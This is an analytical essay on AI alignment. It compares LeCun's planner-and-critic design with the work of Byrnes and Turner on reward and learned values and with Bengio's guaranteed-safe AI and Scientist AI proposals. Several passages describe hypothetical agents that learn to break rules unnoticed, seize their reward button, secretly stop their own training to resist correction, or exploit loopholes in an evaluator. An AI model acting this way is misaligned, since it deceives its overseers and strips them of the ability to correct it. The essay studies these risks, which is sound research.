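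This is Byrnes's answer to LeCun's argument from aircraft. Engineers can learn from a crash because an aircraft cannot obstruct the investigation. But Byrnes's turning point and LeCun's gradual refinement are both forecasts. The two also disagree about the order of work. Byrnes compares LeCun's programme to engineering a new intelligent species while devoting only a few sentences to how to make it care about humans. He would stop the other work until somebody had solved that problem.

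One reader argued that companies might have to solve the problem anyway, because agents that cheat on their rewards would never become very capable. Byrnes disagreed. He imagined a person pressing a button to reward the agent only once they are sure a project has succeeded. This could train an agent to earn a billion dollars without making it care about anyone, and it would work until the agent could seize the button. The reader objected that so much human checking would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. If he is right, people could infer little about an agent's motives from its commercial success.

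### Whether to keep training the critic

LeCun reassures readers that experience corrects the critic. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that these corrections bring the critic closer to the fixed cost, including any mistakes in it. He calls the process sculpting because it shapes what the agent wants. An over-sculpted agent fits its reward function so well that it exploits the function's flaws, while an under-sculpted agent stops learning too early and keeps desires that fit new situations badly.

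The household robot could face both dangers. Suppose its guardrail measures only the force between the robot and a person. People also cried out in early collisions, so the critic learned to predict a high cost whenever someone was likely to cry out. It therefore predicts a high cost when a resident slips on a wet floor, even though the guardrail doesn't count falls. More training would teach the critic to predict no cost for falls, and the robot would become less careful. But if the guardrail counted falls correctly and the critic had been trained only on floors that dry fast, stopping the training would leave its mistake about slower-drying floors, such as wet stone, uncorrected.

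Byrnes thinks that simply stopping all changes to the critic after a set time is too crude. It would help only if the agent learned the intended goal before the loopholes, and he doubts that it would. An agent may learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because what directly annoys people is catching the agent misleading them. He therefore looks at ways to block some changes to the critic and allow others.

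In his earlier *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes proposed that engineers find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the world model, give it a very high value directly in the critic, and then stop other desires from overtaking it. He asks how they would know that the numbers they found stand for human flourishing and not for a person saying the words. He also asks whether the agent would persuade itself that people were flourishing when they were not. He thinks not, because the agent would judge that plan by its present values, just as a person who loves the moon would not agree to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. A commenter observes that humans deceive themselves in this way all the time.

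Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023. The meaning of "flourishing" shifts as an agent learns more, and new technology can produce cases that fit some parts of the concept and violate others. In such cases, people can consult their innate social reactions again, but an agent with only the inserted concept has nothing comparable, so Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that would look blatant to humans.

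An agent could also protect its own desires by avoiding experiences that would change its critic, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to start wanting them. That would be welcome if its desires were good, but dangerous otherwise. Other researchers instead want the agent's desires to fit the reward closely. A reader of Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) pointed to proposals for agents that let people shut them down, which work only if the agent really optimizes its reward.

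### Rewards that take thoughts into account

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's actions and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. He argues that such rewards lead to scheming. An agent that breaks a small rule unnoticed and benefits from it learns that it can gain by breaking rules unnoticed, and each further success reinforces this.

Human compassion works differently, according to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Byrnes hypothesizes that innate circuits detect faces, voices and touch, and that a learned detector of people trains only while those circuits are active. When nobody is there, the detector stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. Thinking about hurting an absent friend therefore feels bad, and getting away with it does not weaken the feeling. The brain would then have a built-in mechanism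 that selectively stops sculpting.

LeCun's intrinsic cost falls between the two kinds. It scores states the agent only imagines, so a predicted injury to somebody in another room can count. But a formula that measures only injuries would give an honest plan and a deceitful one the same score if both caused the same injuries. Rewards that depend on thoughts are not enough by themselves either, since Byrnes counts curiosity among them and thinks it makes matters worse.

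In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes returns to the idea of copying human social instincts and discusses three ways it could fail. The agent might care about the wrong set of beings. Human honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a far more capable AI. Desires about future outcomes, which he thinks a useful agent needs, might in time crowd out desires to act decently.

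History partly supports the worry about whom the agent would care about. A commenter on the sculpting post points out that for most of history hardly anybody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. Those people presumably had the same innate social drives as people now. The commenter concludes that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, and that people first learn it as facts about the world and only later come to feel it.

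## The case that learned values matter more than the fixed signal

Byrnes sees a gap between the fixed signal and an agent's learned values as a danger that engineers have to manage. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks such a gap is normal and may even protect people. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward shapes an agent's values during training but usually does not become what the agent seeks. Later that year he argued against building agents whose only aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, a description that comes close to fitting LeCun's planner.

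### How reward can shape values without becoming a goal

Turner developed shard theory with Quintin Pope. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. The research centre CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoc, summarised the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers an innate reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend. If this happens often enough, it produces a value that influences later decisions about friends.

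In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that is not the trainer's final goal.

The idea is clearest in policy-gradient methods, which train a policy directly from reward. The simplest update is:

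θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction that makes the action more likely. A reward of 5 moves the parameters five times as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the other way. R appears only in the update, and the policy takes the state as its input, so after training it can run without a reward signal.

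Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network, strengthening the computations active at that moment, which deal with rubbish and bins. The robot may later discover that the button causes these updates, but its training has given it no tendency to pursue them for their own sake. It also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of binning rubbish.

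Training selects the agents that collect the most reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours reaching reward. This is a good argument, but the process it describes is also how goal misgeneralization begins. An agent that had learned to seek red objects would go wrong as soon as a second one appeared.

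Designers also add some selection pressure when they choose learning methods that collect a lot of reward. The discussion under *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* mentions the effort that went into Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning agent with a world model. One participant concluded that this pressure was probably too weak to produce policies with reward as a goal.

### The drug a person has never tried

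Some mathematical results seem to contradict Turner, because they prove that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the most reward. One such method, value iteration, keeps an estimate V for every state and updates it repeatedly:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions, of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Turner's example is a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 100, the journey takes three steps, and γ is 0.9 (these numbers are invented). The state where the drug is at hand has a value of 100, and the three states before it have values of 90, 81 and 72.9. If staying at home is worth 10 in total, a person following the method will travel to take the drug.

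Turner answers that real learners do not meet the conditions of these theorems. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. He thinks a person who has never taken the drug avoids it for the following reasons:

1. The drug would trigger a very large innate reward.
2. The person has never received that reward, so it has not strengthened any thought about obtaining the drug.
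3. Other rewards have already taught the person to care about particular things, such as friends or dogs.
4. The person can foresee that taking the drug would change these values and leave less room for friends and dogs.
5. The person judges this future by present values and finds it bad.
6. The person therefore avoids the drug, so the reward that would have changed those values never comes.

The person's low opinion of the drug is wrong as a forecast of innate reward, but the error protects them. Turner expects a sufficiently reflective AI to avoid its reward button for the same reason.

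Turner gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. The soldier is not collecting innate reward, so Turner infers that he acts on values that earlier rewards produced. Turner also cites a 1986 journal article about a woman who received a brain electrode for chronic pain and could operate it herself. She found the stimulation erotic and turned it up almost to full power. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children and developed an open sore on the finger that adjusted the current.

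Turner uses her case to show that human reward circuitry is not safe to maximize. It also shows how easily the protection in his drug example can fail. The woman accepted the electrode for another reason, and once she felt the stimulation, her earlier values did not stop her. Because of this danger, Turner would keep the button away from an AI until it could foresee the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib.

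Psychology supports only part of shard theory. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a review from 2024, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known types of learning such as conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less dependent on the situation in which a person learned them.

### Whether the argument covers an agent that plans

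In September 2023, Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* that limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without using a world model. He expects similar conclusions for agents with a world model, but he is less sure of them. He thinks whether they hold probably depends on how much of the agent's computation during a decision is search. At one extreme is AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches for the actions with the highest expected reward, and Turner accepts that it would seek reward. He does not expect this of a tree search that uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where it stops.

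The pseudonymous writer gwern thinks Turner treats the important cases as exceptions. He sees model-free learning as only a first step, and he objects to confining planners such as the game-playing program AlphaZero to a footnote. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by this dispute, asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms have reward as their optimization target.

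LeCun's agent matches Turner's account only when its trained policy acts alone. When it plans, the intrinsic cost helps to choose the action.

Suppose the household robot comes across a charging mat it has never used, and a fault in the battery formula gives each state on the mat an intrinsic cost of −20. The robot's critic forecasts a cost of 5 for each state, because the robot has learned that leaving the table uncleared leads to trouble. The total is −15 per state, compared with 2 for clearing the table, so the planner chooses the mat. A person in this position could refuse because of learned values, but the robot's fixed cost outweighs its critic's forecast.

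If the mat is too far away for the plan to reach it, the robot depends on its critic, and Turner's argument applies better. A critic with no experience of such mats has no particular tendency to favour one. But the critic can also train on simulated states. The fixed formula would score a simulated visit to the mat at −20, and the critic would learn to predict that score. The robot could then come to prefer the mat without touching it, which removes the second step of the drug argument.

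The same feature is useful when the formula is right, because a correct guardrail still counts against a harmful plan even if the critic has learned to rate the plan favorably. An agent of the kind Turner describes would have no such check outside its learned values.

### The case against searching for highly rated plans

Turner directs his second argument at the planner. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She can make him care about doing what she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour, or make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first result evaluation-child and the second value-child.

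At first the two children act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that brings her son near the teacher. As evaluation-child learns to predict her ratings, he spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. Once he is much smarter than his mother, he finds that drawing a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would get a rating of 10 million, while honest work gets 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles because they involve no work.

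Evaluation-child searches for whatever his model of his mother rates highest, and that search leads him to the model's mistakes even if he never deceives her or interferes with her. Byrnes saw this danger in LeCun's planner. LeCun considers his agent safe because it can only pursue its objective within the guardrails, whereas Turner thinks that pursuing only a score is what makes an agent unsafe.

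*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about helper models, which provide training signals or checks for a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper when it is trained to optimize the helper's output than when its goal is largely independent of that output.

Turner is 95% confident that evaluators of real-world plans will score some inputs highly for reasons unrelated to what the evaluators are meant to judge. A more intelligent evaluator does not reassure him, because the planner can search for whatever weaknesses the evaluator still has. He also points out that nobody has written a safe objective even for seemingly simple jobs, such as making diamonds or duplicating a strawberry. He takes this as a sign that the method is at fault, not just the complexity of human values. But it could equally mean that every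 way of giving a machine a goal is hard.

His objection does not cover all planning. Someone might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He is evaluating plans, but he wants to have fun, not to find the plan with the highest possible rating. Because he considers only a few ordinary options, he is also unlikely to misjudge one badly. Turner thinks a reflective agent would choose what to think about in a similar way. If it wanted diamonds, it would avoid lines of thought that were likely to mislead it, since being misled produces no diamonds.

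Turner's own sketch of such an agent is closer to LeCun's design than this suggests. The agent starts with an empty plan, has a learned generator propose five changes at a time, and keeps the first change that increases the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out, but the agent still scores plans and searches for higher-scoring ones. Its safety would have to come from the changes the generator proposes and from the agent's ability to foresee its own mistakes. LeCun's actor could also propose only familiar kinds of plan, though nothing in his design makes it reflect on whether its cost is misleading it.

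Byrnes made a related objection. He thought Turner was really opposing simple, unchanging evaluators that have to judge an enormous range of plans. An agent that directly values diamonds still relies on its own idea of a diamond, which may differ from its designer's. A plan that the designer considers an exploit may seem to the agent like a clever way to make diamonds. After they talked, Turner attributed part of their disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified that he meant agents whose main or only aim is a high evaluation.

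### Whether the learned values would be the right ones

The drug argument also depends on the learned values staying the same. In a policy-gradient method, the update doesn't require the policy to represent reward. LeCun's critic, by contrast, trains to match the intrinsic cost, so a mismatch can last only where the critic gets no relevant examples or stops learning. Byrnes's dilemma about how long to keep training the critic applies here too.

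Turner expects a very capable agent to stop rewards from changing it, perhaps by secretly setting its learning rate to zero. He concludes that designers should concentrate on the values the agent forms early and midway through training. But, as Byrnes noted of agents that protect their own desires, locking in values is welcome only if the values are good. Pope has remarked that an AI would probably want control of its reward button just to prevent changes to its values that it did not endorse. He calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but people lose control of the button either way. So even an agent that values people and not the signal could have a reason to seize the signal.

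Rohin Shah, who worked on the experiment with the coloured spheres, asked Turner how the mother would get value-child in the first place. Shah suggested she might instead get a child who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect. He said a person's love of candy consists of many small learned tendencies, and the person would still want candy after losing one of them, such as salivating at the word "candy".

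Shah accepted that small gaps may be harmless, but he worried about values that aim at the wrong thing. A trainer might reward an agent for making pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner's candy example does not answer this worry, because the agent's tendencies would all work well, but toward the wrong goal.

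Learned values can also attach to means, and Turner himself expects agents to start valuing things for their own sake that were once only useful for something else. The fixed signal may contain the same confusion from the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A designer who rewarded the household robot for closed cupboards, because open ones can hurt people, would be making this mistake. Learned values that departed from such a reward might be an improvement, but only if they moved towards safety and not further towards closed cupboards.

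In 2022 Turner argued that an agent could not become attached to reward early in training because it would not yet have the concept. By 2025 he had recognized that a system may already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously. He has also clarified that his claim was never about agents that earn reward by doing the job in an unintended way, so a robot that clears the table by throwing away the plates is not evidence against it.

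To meet the test he has described, a system trained with standard reinforcement learning, without being told or shown how to maximize reward, would have to reliably choose a higher reward signal over a completed task, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself. The robot on the charging mat would not meet this test, because it leaves its cost formula alone and only finds the state that the formula scores lowest.

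## The case for stating goals over a readable model, or for having no goal

Turner and Byrnes disagree about how far to trust an agent's learned values, but both expect such values to steer it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has worked on two proposals that give learned values a smaller role. In guaranteed-safe AI, people define harm in terms of a world model they can read, and a separate program checks the actions the AI proposes. In Scientist AI, the central system only estimates probabilities and has no goal. Both proposals reflect two doubts about designs like LeCun's: whether people can safely state a goal over a representation that nobody can read, and whether a trained evaluator should decide what an agent does.

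### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- The world model predicts how the AI's outputs would affect the world. Ideally, people can read and audit it.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Both hold only relative to the world model.

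The specification refers to the world model's variables, which for the household robot could include "the hall floor is wet" and "a person falls". It might require the chance of a fall within two hours of mopping to stay below 1 in 10,000. Anyone can read this rule and object to the two hours or to the limit. A guardrail computed from LeCun's latent state is much harder to criticize, because nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers it uses.

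Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, unlike a cost that can always go lower. Once the risk of a fall is below the limit, the robot gains nothing by searching for stranger plans that score better. LeCun's guardrails have the same advantage if they are constraints.

The proposal does not depend on how engineers build the AI itself. The robot may use an unreadable planner, critic or policy, as long as the verifier approves the result. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable policy, as the rules of chess are simpler than a method for playing it well.

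They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each provides. For world models, a trained simulator that nobody can read is at level 1 of 5, and LeCun's world model seems to belong there. At level 3, experts have audited the whole model. For the verifier, a strong guarantee requires at least level 8 of 10, where engineers can calculate how much a check of limited length leaves uncovered.

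The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven to meet the specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the AI for signs that the model is wrong, with a simpler backup system that can bring the AI to a safe state.

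LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe by refining it, as they did with aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasize theory instead. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The two views are compatible, since engineers also learned from the collapses, but the bridge example suggests that testing and repair were not enough.

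### Where Bengio and his colleagues locate the two faults

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI, traces wrong goals in reinforcement learning to two sources. The first is misspecification of the objective that people choose for training. The paper describes this as a fundamental difficulty, because a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. The second is goal misgeneralization, which arises when the agent learns from limited data.

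The paper also considers an agent with a main goal and a separate safety goal, similar to LeCun's task cost and guardrails. If the safety goal were perfect, the danger would be small. In practice, the two goals would probably conflict, and the agent would look for loopholes in the safety goal to achieve the main one.

The paper treats an agent that seizes control of its reward mechanism as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because people wanted it to learn the task. This classification is less clear than its others, because the paper also argues that seizing the mechanism is the best way to maximize reward. An agent that did so would have understood the training objective correctly, so the fault looks more like misspecification.

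Bengio and his co-authors see the same weakness in guaranteed-safe AI, since a proof cannot fix an imperfect specification. They suggest blocking an action if any plausible reading of the safety rule gives too high a probability of harm. Suppose "hurt" could mean either a forceful collision or any injury that the robot causes, and the limit is 1%. Mopping the stone floor has a 0% probability of harm under the first reading and 4% under the second, so the robot doesn't mop, whereas a robot that measured only force would. But if "hurt" could also mean "annoy", the rule might forbid vacuuming, so somebody still has to decide which readings are plausible.

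### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio now develops Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it does have one if its designer gives one class double weight.

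Scientist AI's predictor takes a statement and a context and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If a shop claims on its website that a stone floor dries in ten minutes, the data record that the shop made this claim. The statement that the floor dries that fast is separate, and the predictor has to estimate its probability.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed collection of data. The paper requires that training never favour a predictor because of what its predictions bring about. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. It also means engineers can't choose between saved versions of the predictor by comparing their results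 in use.

LeCun's critic is also a predictor, which narrows the difference between the two designs, but some of its training data come from states that the agent reached by following plans the critic had helped to choose. Scientist AI's predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and engineers must train a new version to include later observations. A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and explanations, which the predictor evaluates. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to the actor and critic of reinforcement learning. They do not require the generator to be neutral, because its proposals have no effect without the predictor's approval.

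The predictor can also act as a guardrail for another AI. People choose a harmful event, H, and the guardrail compares its probability if the AI acts with its probability if the AI does nothing:

Δ = log-odds(H if the AI acts) − log-odds(H if it does nothing)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail blocks the action if Δ reaches a threshold, α. Suppose mopping raises the chance of a fall from 1% to 3%. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.48, so Δ is 1.12. The guardrail would stop the robot from mopping if α were 1, but not if α were 1.2. The method assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which would be false if the robot were holding a hot pan above a child. Many individually acceptable actions could also add up to a serious risk, so Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check the whole sequence separately.

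### What the safety theorem covers

Even with this training, chance might produce a predictor that hides dangers in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this probability:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Possible predictors are grouped by their training error, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

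The proof is simple if C is assumed to be finite, and the hard part is showing that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only 1 predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They offer this only as an illustration and acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice.

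A single error is enough to cause the fall on the wet stone floor. The theorem addresses the danger that a predictor has a hidden goal. It leaves out mistakes caused by missing data, so it would not cover a predictor whose data included only floors that dry quickly. A good Bayesian predictor should at least be less certain about an unfamiliar floor, and a cautious guardrail could use that uncertainty.

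### What happens to the six entry points

The table applies both proposals to the six places where a wrong goal could enter LeCun's agent. The entries for Scientist AI are for a setup in which the predictor checks a separate agent's actions.

| Entry point | Guaranteed-safe AI | Scientist AI as a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the fixed cost | Moves into the specification | Moves into the choice of H and α |
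| Encoder | Remains wherever a trained network links a concept to the world | Moves into what the predictor takes words to mean |
| World model | Remains, but people can audit it | Remains, but the predictor weighs many theories |
| Critic | Closes for harms that the specification and world model cover | Moves into errors in the predictor's estimates |
| Configurator | Moves into the choice and ranking of rules | Moves into the code that decides what to ask |
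| Policy | Closes for the same harms as the critic | Closes only for actions that the guardrail correctly blocks |

Guaranteed-safe AI does the most to keep a wrong goal from entering through the critic or the policy. If the critic wrongly gives a low cost to mopping a stone floor, the verifier can reject the plan. But the critic could still lead the agent to a useless plan, such as moving the same plate back and forth all evening, because the specification covers only safety.

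Neither proposal closes the first entry point. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Somebody still has to turn that phrase into mathematics, which is Byrnes's objection to LeCun. Bengio and colleagues make this easier by letting people describe H in ordinary language. But they say that a description of harm able to withstand an optimizer would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They need less than that because H affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training. An agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes would still be optimizing against H, and their guarantee does not cover deliberately misleading queries.

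The encoder's problem also persists. Even a fully readable model needs input about what is in the room now, and some trained network has to detect whether the shape under a blanket is a person. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such networks in one version of the specification. They also point out that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole system, such as a self-driving car, without defining it for each part, such as the car's object detector. The household robot could follow a rule against touching anything that moves, which would protect a child even if the robot mistook the child for a dog.

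In Scientist AI, the meaning of a statement comes from how people use its words across many contexts. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption that experiments must confirm. The predictor might also have learned something that it cannot express in words. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but holds that it will not lie. This helps much more if the guardrail permits only actions that the predictor confidently rates as safe than if it permits everything the predictor does not rate as dangerous.

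Guaranteed-safe AI offers a more definite improvement for the configurator. In their self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues use a "rulebook" that ranks some rules above others. A household robot with a similar rulebook could rank "do not hurt people" above "clear the table" for every task. No trained module could then reduce the weight of the safety rule, though people could still rank the rules badly.

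### How LeCun's side could reply

A supporter of LeCun's design could answer that readable models will not work for a robot that learns from cameras. His encoder learns its own description of a scene because nobody could write down everything that matters in a kitchen. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the point. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and accept that this trade-off may be fundamental. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct".

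Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping the model readable by listing everything a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. This makes the AI less useful. If the model allows for a child running in any direction, the verifier may never let the robot carry a knife across the kitchen. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That is a good reply to the objection that the world is too complex to predict, but it does not show that people could read such models. LeCun's agent, if it worked, would have an accurate model that people could not read.

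*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the agent learns a predictive model and builds a symbolic description alongside it for a verifier to analyse. The paper cites research with methods for measuring the error this simplification introduces. If the approach works with camera input and in crowded homes, much of the first reply from LeCun's side would no longer hold.

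Their other reply is that a system that acts needs an objective. Scientist AI's predictor can estimate whether a plate will break, but it will not clear the table. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, thinks the demand for agents was the biggest practical objection to the proposal until recently. In the interview, Bengio says the honest predictor can also be used to build a policy and an agent with similar guarantees. But Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover agents built on the predictor. Such an agent would again need a task and a way to divide it into subgoals, and its designers could get either wrong.

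However, the proposals are not complete alternatives to LeCun's agent. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Scientist AI could in principle act as a guardrail for any agent, however it was built. LeCun's planner could therefore search for a way to clear the table while a separate predictor checked its plans. LeCun and Bengio would still disagree about where the guardrail belongs. LeCun wants it inside the search, where its gradient helps the planner find a safe plan. Bengio's guardrail judges the finished plan from outside, so the planner gets less help satisfying it but also less information about how to exploit its mistakes.

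## What happens when a planner searches against a learned critic

LeCun treats the critic's mistakes as prediction errors that experience can correct, whereas Byrnes expects the planner to choose plans whose costs the critic underestimates. The damage depends on how large the rare errors are, how far ahead the agent plans, and how the forecasts count toward a plan's total cost.

### Why the chosen plan looks too good

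Suppose every plan the household robot considers has a true cost of 10, and the critic's error on each plan is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic's forecasts are then correct on average, but the robot carries out the plan with the lowest forecast. That forecast averages about 7.5 when the robot considers 100 plans and about 6.1 when it considers 10,000, even though the plan's true cost is still 10.

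This does no harm, since all the plans are equally good. If the true costs also vary along a bell curve, a wider search still helps. With a standard deviation of 3 for the true costs and 1 for the errors, the best-looking of 100 plans has a true cost about 7.1 below average, and the critic underestimates that cost by only 0.8. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the chosen plan is still slightly better than average.

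Rare, large errors are more dangerous because they can make the agent choose worse plans as it searches more. Suppose one plan in a thousand resembles Byrnes's strange plan, with a forecast of 2 and a true cost of 40. Every other plan has a true cost of 10 and an accurate forecast. A planner that considers 10 random plans seldom finds a strange one, and the average true cost of its choices is 10.3. With 1,000 random plans the average rises to 29, and with 10,000 it is almost exactly 40.

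It is therefore hard to tell from a critic's average error whether a planner can safely search against it. The risk also depends on how independent the critic's errors are across plans. The critic makes mostly the same errors on 10,000 small variations of one route, so they give the planner far fewer chances to find a bad forecast than 10,000 unrelated plans would.

### Planning further ahead

The critic matters less when the agent plans further ahead. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose through errors in its learned parts. Their agent plans H steps with a learned world model, adds up the rewards and adds the critic's value for the last predicted state. The agent knows the reward function exactly, as LeCun's agent knows its intrinsic cost. Compared with the best possible behaviour, it loses at most:

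2 / (1 − γᴴ) × (C + εₚ/2 + γᴴ × εᵥ)

The discount is γ, the critic's largest error in any state is εᵥ, and εₚ is the most by which the search can miss the best plan. C is the effect of errors in the world model:

C = εₘ × [Rmax × (γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γᴴ⁻¹) + H × γᴴ × Vmax]

Here εₘ is the largest error in the world model's probabilities for the next state, Rmax is the highest reward for one step, and Vmax is the highest value the critic can output. The table shows how the limit changes with H when γ is 0.95, the critic's error is 10, εₘ is 0.01, Rmax is 1 and Vmax is 5.

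| Steps planned (H) | Critic's share of the limit | World model's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 68 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 6.3 |

The world model's share grows because each predicted step adds its error to the earlier ones. If the critic's error were only 1, the two shares together would fall to 5.4 at 20 steps, then rise to 6.5 at 50, so a longer plan is not always better. The growth in the world model's share depends on the critic's range. If the critic could output 20, the highest value these rewards allow, C would still increase with H, but the world model's share of the limit would stay at 7.6.

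*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a related limit on planning error for the kind of world model LeCun favours, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the next learned representation rather than the next image. The limit over T steps is about T times the limit for one step.

These limits are upper bounds, and the actual loss may be lower. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.95, no agent can lose more than 20, so a limit of 380 excludes no possible loss. A limit of 11 from the critic and 4.2 from the world model does at least exclude the worst outcomes.

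The discount also hides the harms for which LeCun's agent most needs a critic. If each step takes a second, a discount of 0.95 gives a fall one hour later almost no weight. A designer who cared about such falls might choose 0.9997, which gives a cost an hour away about a third of its full weight. The critic's share at 20 steps would then be about 3,300 instead of 11, because most of the weight would be on costs after the end of the plan.

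The theorem is even harder to use as a guarantee, because εᵥ is the critic's largest error in any state. Engineers can measure the critic's average error in the homes where it was trained. But if the critic is wrong by 10 about wet stone floors, εᵥ is at least 10, even if the error is only 0.1 everywhere else. Distribution shift can bring the agent into states where nobody has measured the error. Sikchi and colleagues also prove a version that uses the world model's average error on its training data, plus a penalty for straying from that data, but this version still uses the critic's worst-case error.

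### Whether the formula counts later costs twice

A perfect critic could also mislead the planner if LeCun's formula is taken literally. In his 2022 paper, the cost of a plan is the sum of C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s) over all predicted states. This sum can count a cost once when it occurs and again when the critic forecasts it from an earlier state. LeCun does not discuss this problem, and the following calculation is not his.

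Suppose two plans have three steps each, nothing costly happens afterwards, and the critic perfectly predicts the intrinsic cost one step later.

| | Intrinsic costs | Critic's forecasts | True total | LeCun's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Plan B | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

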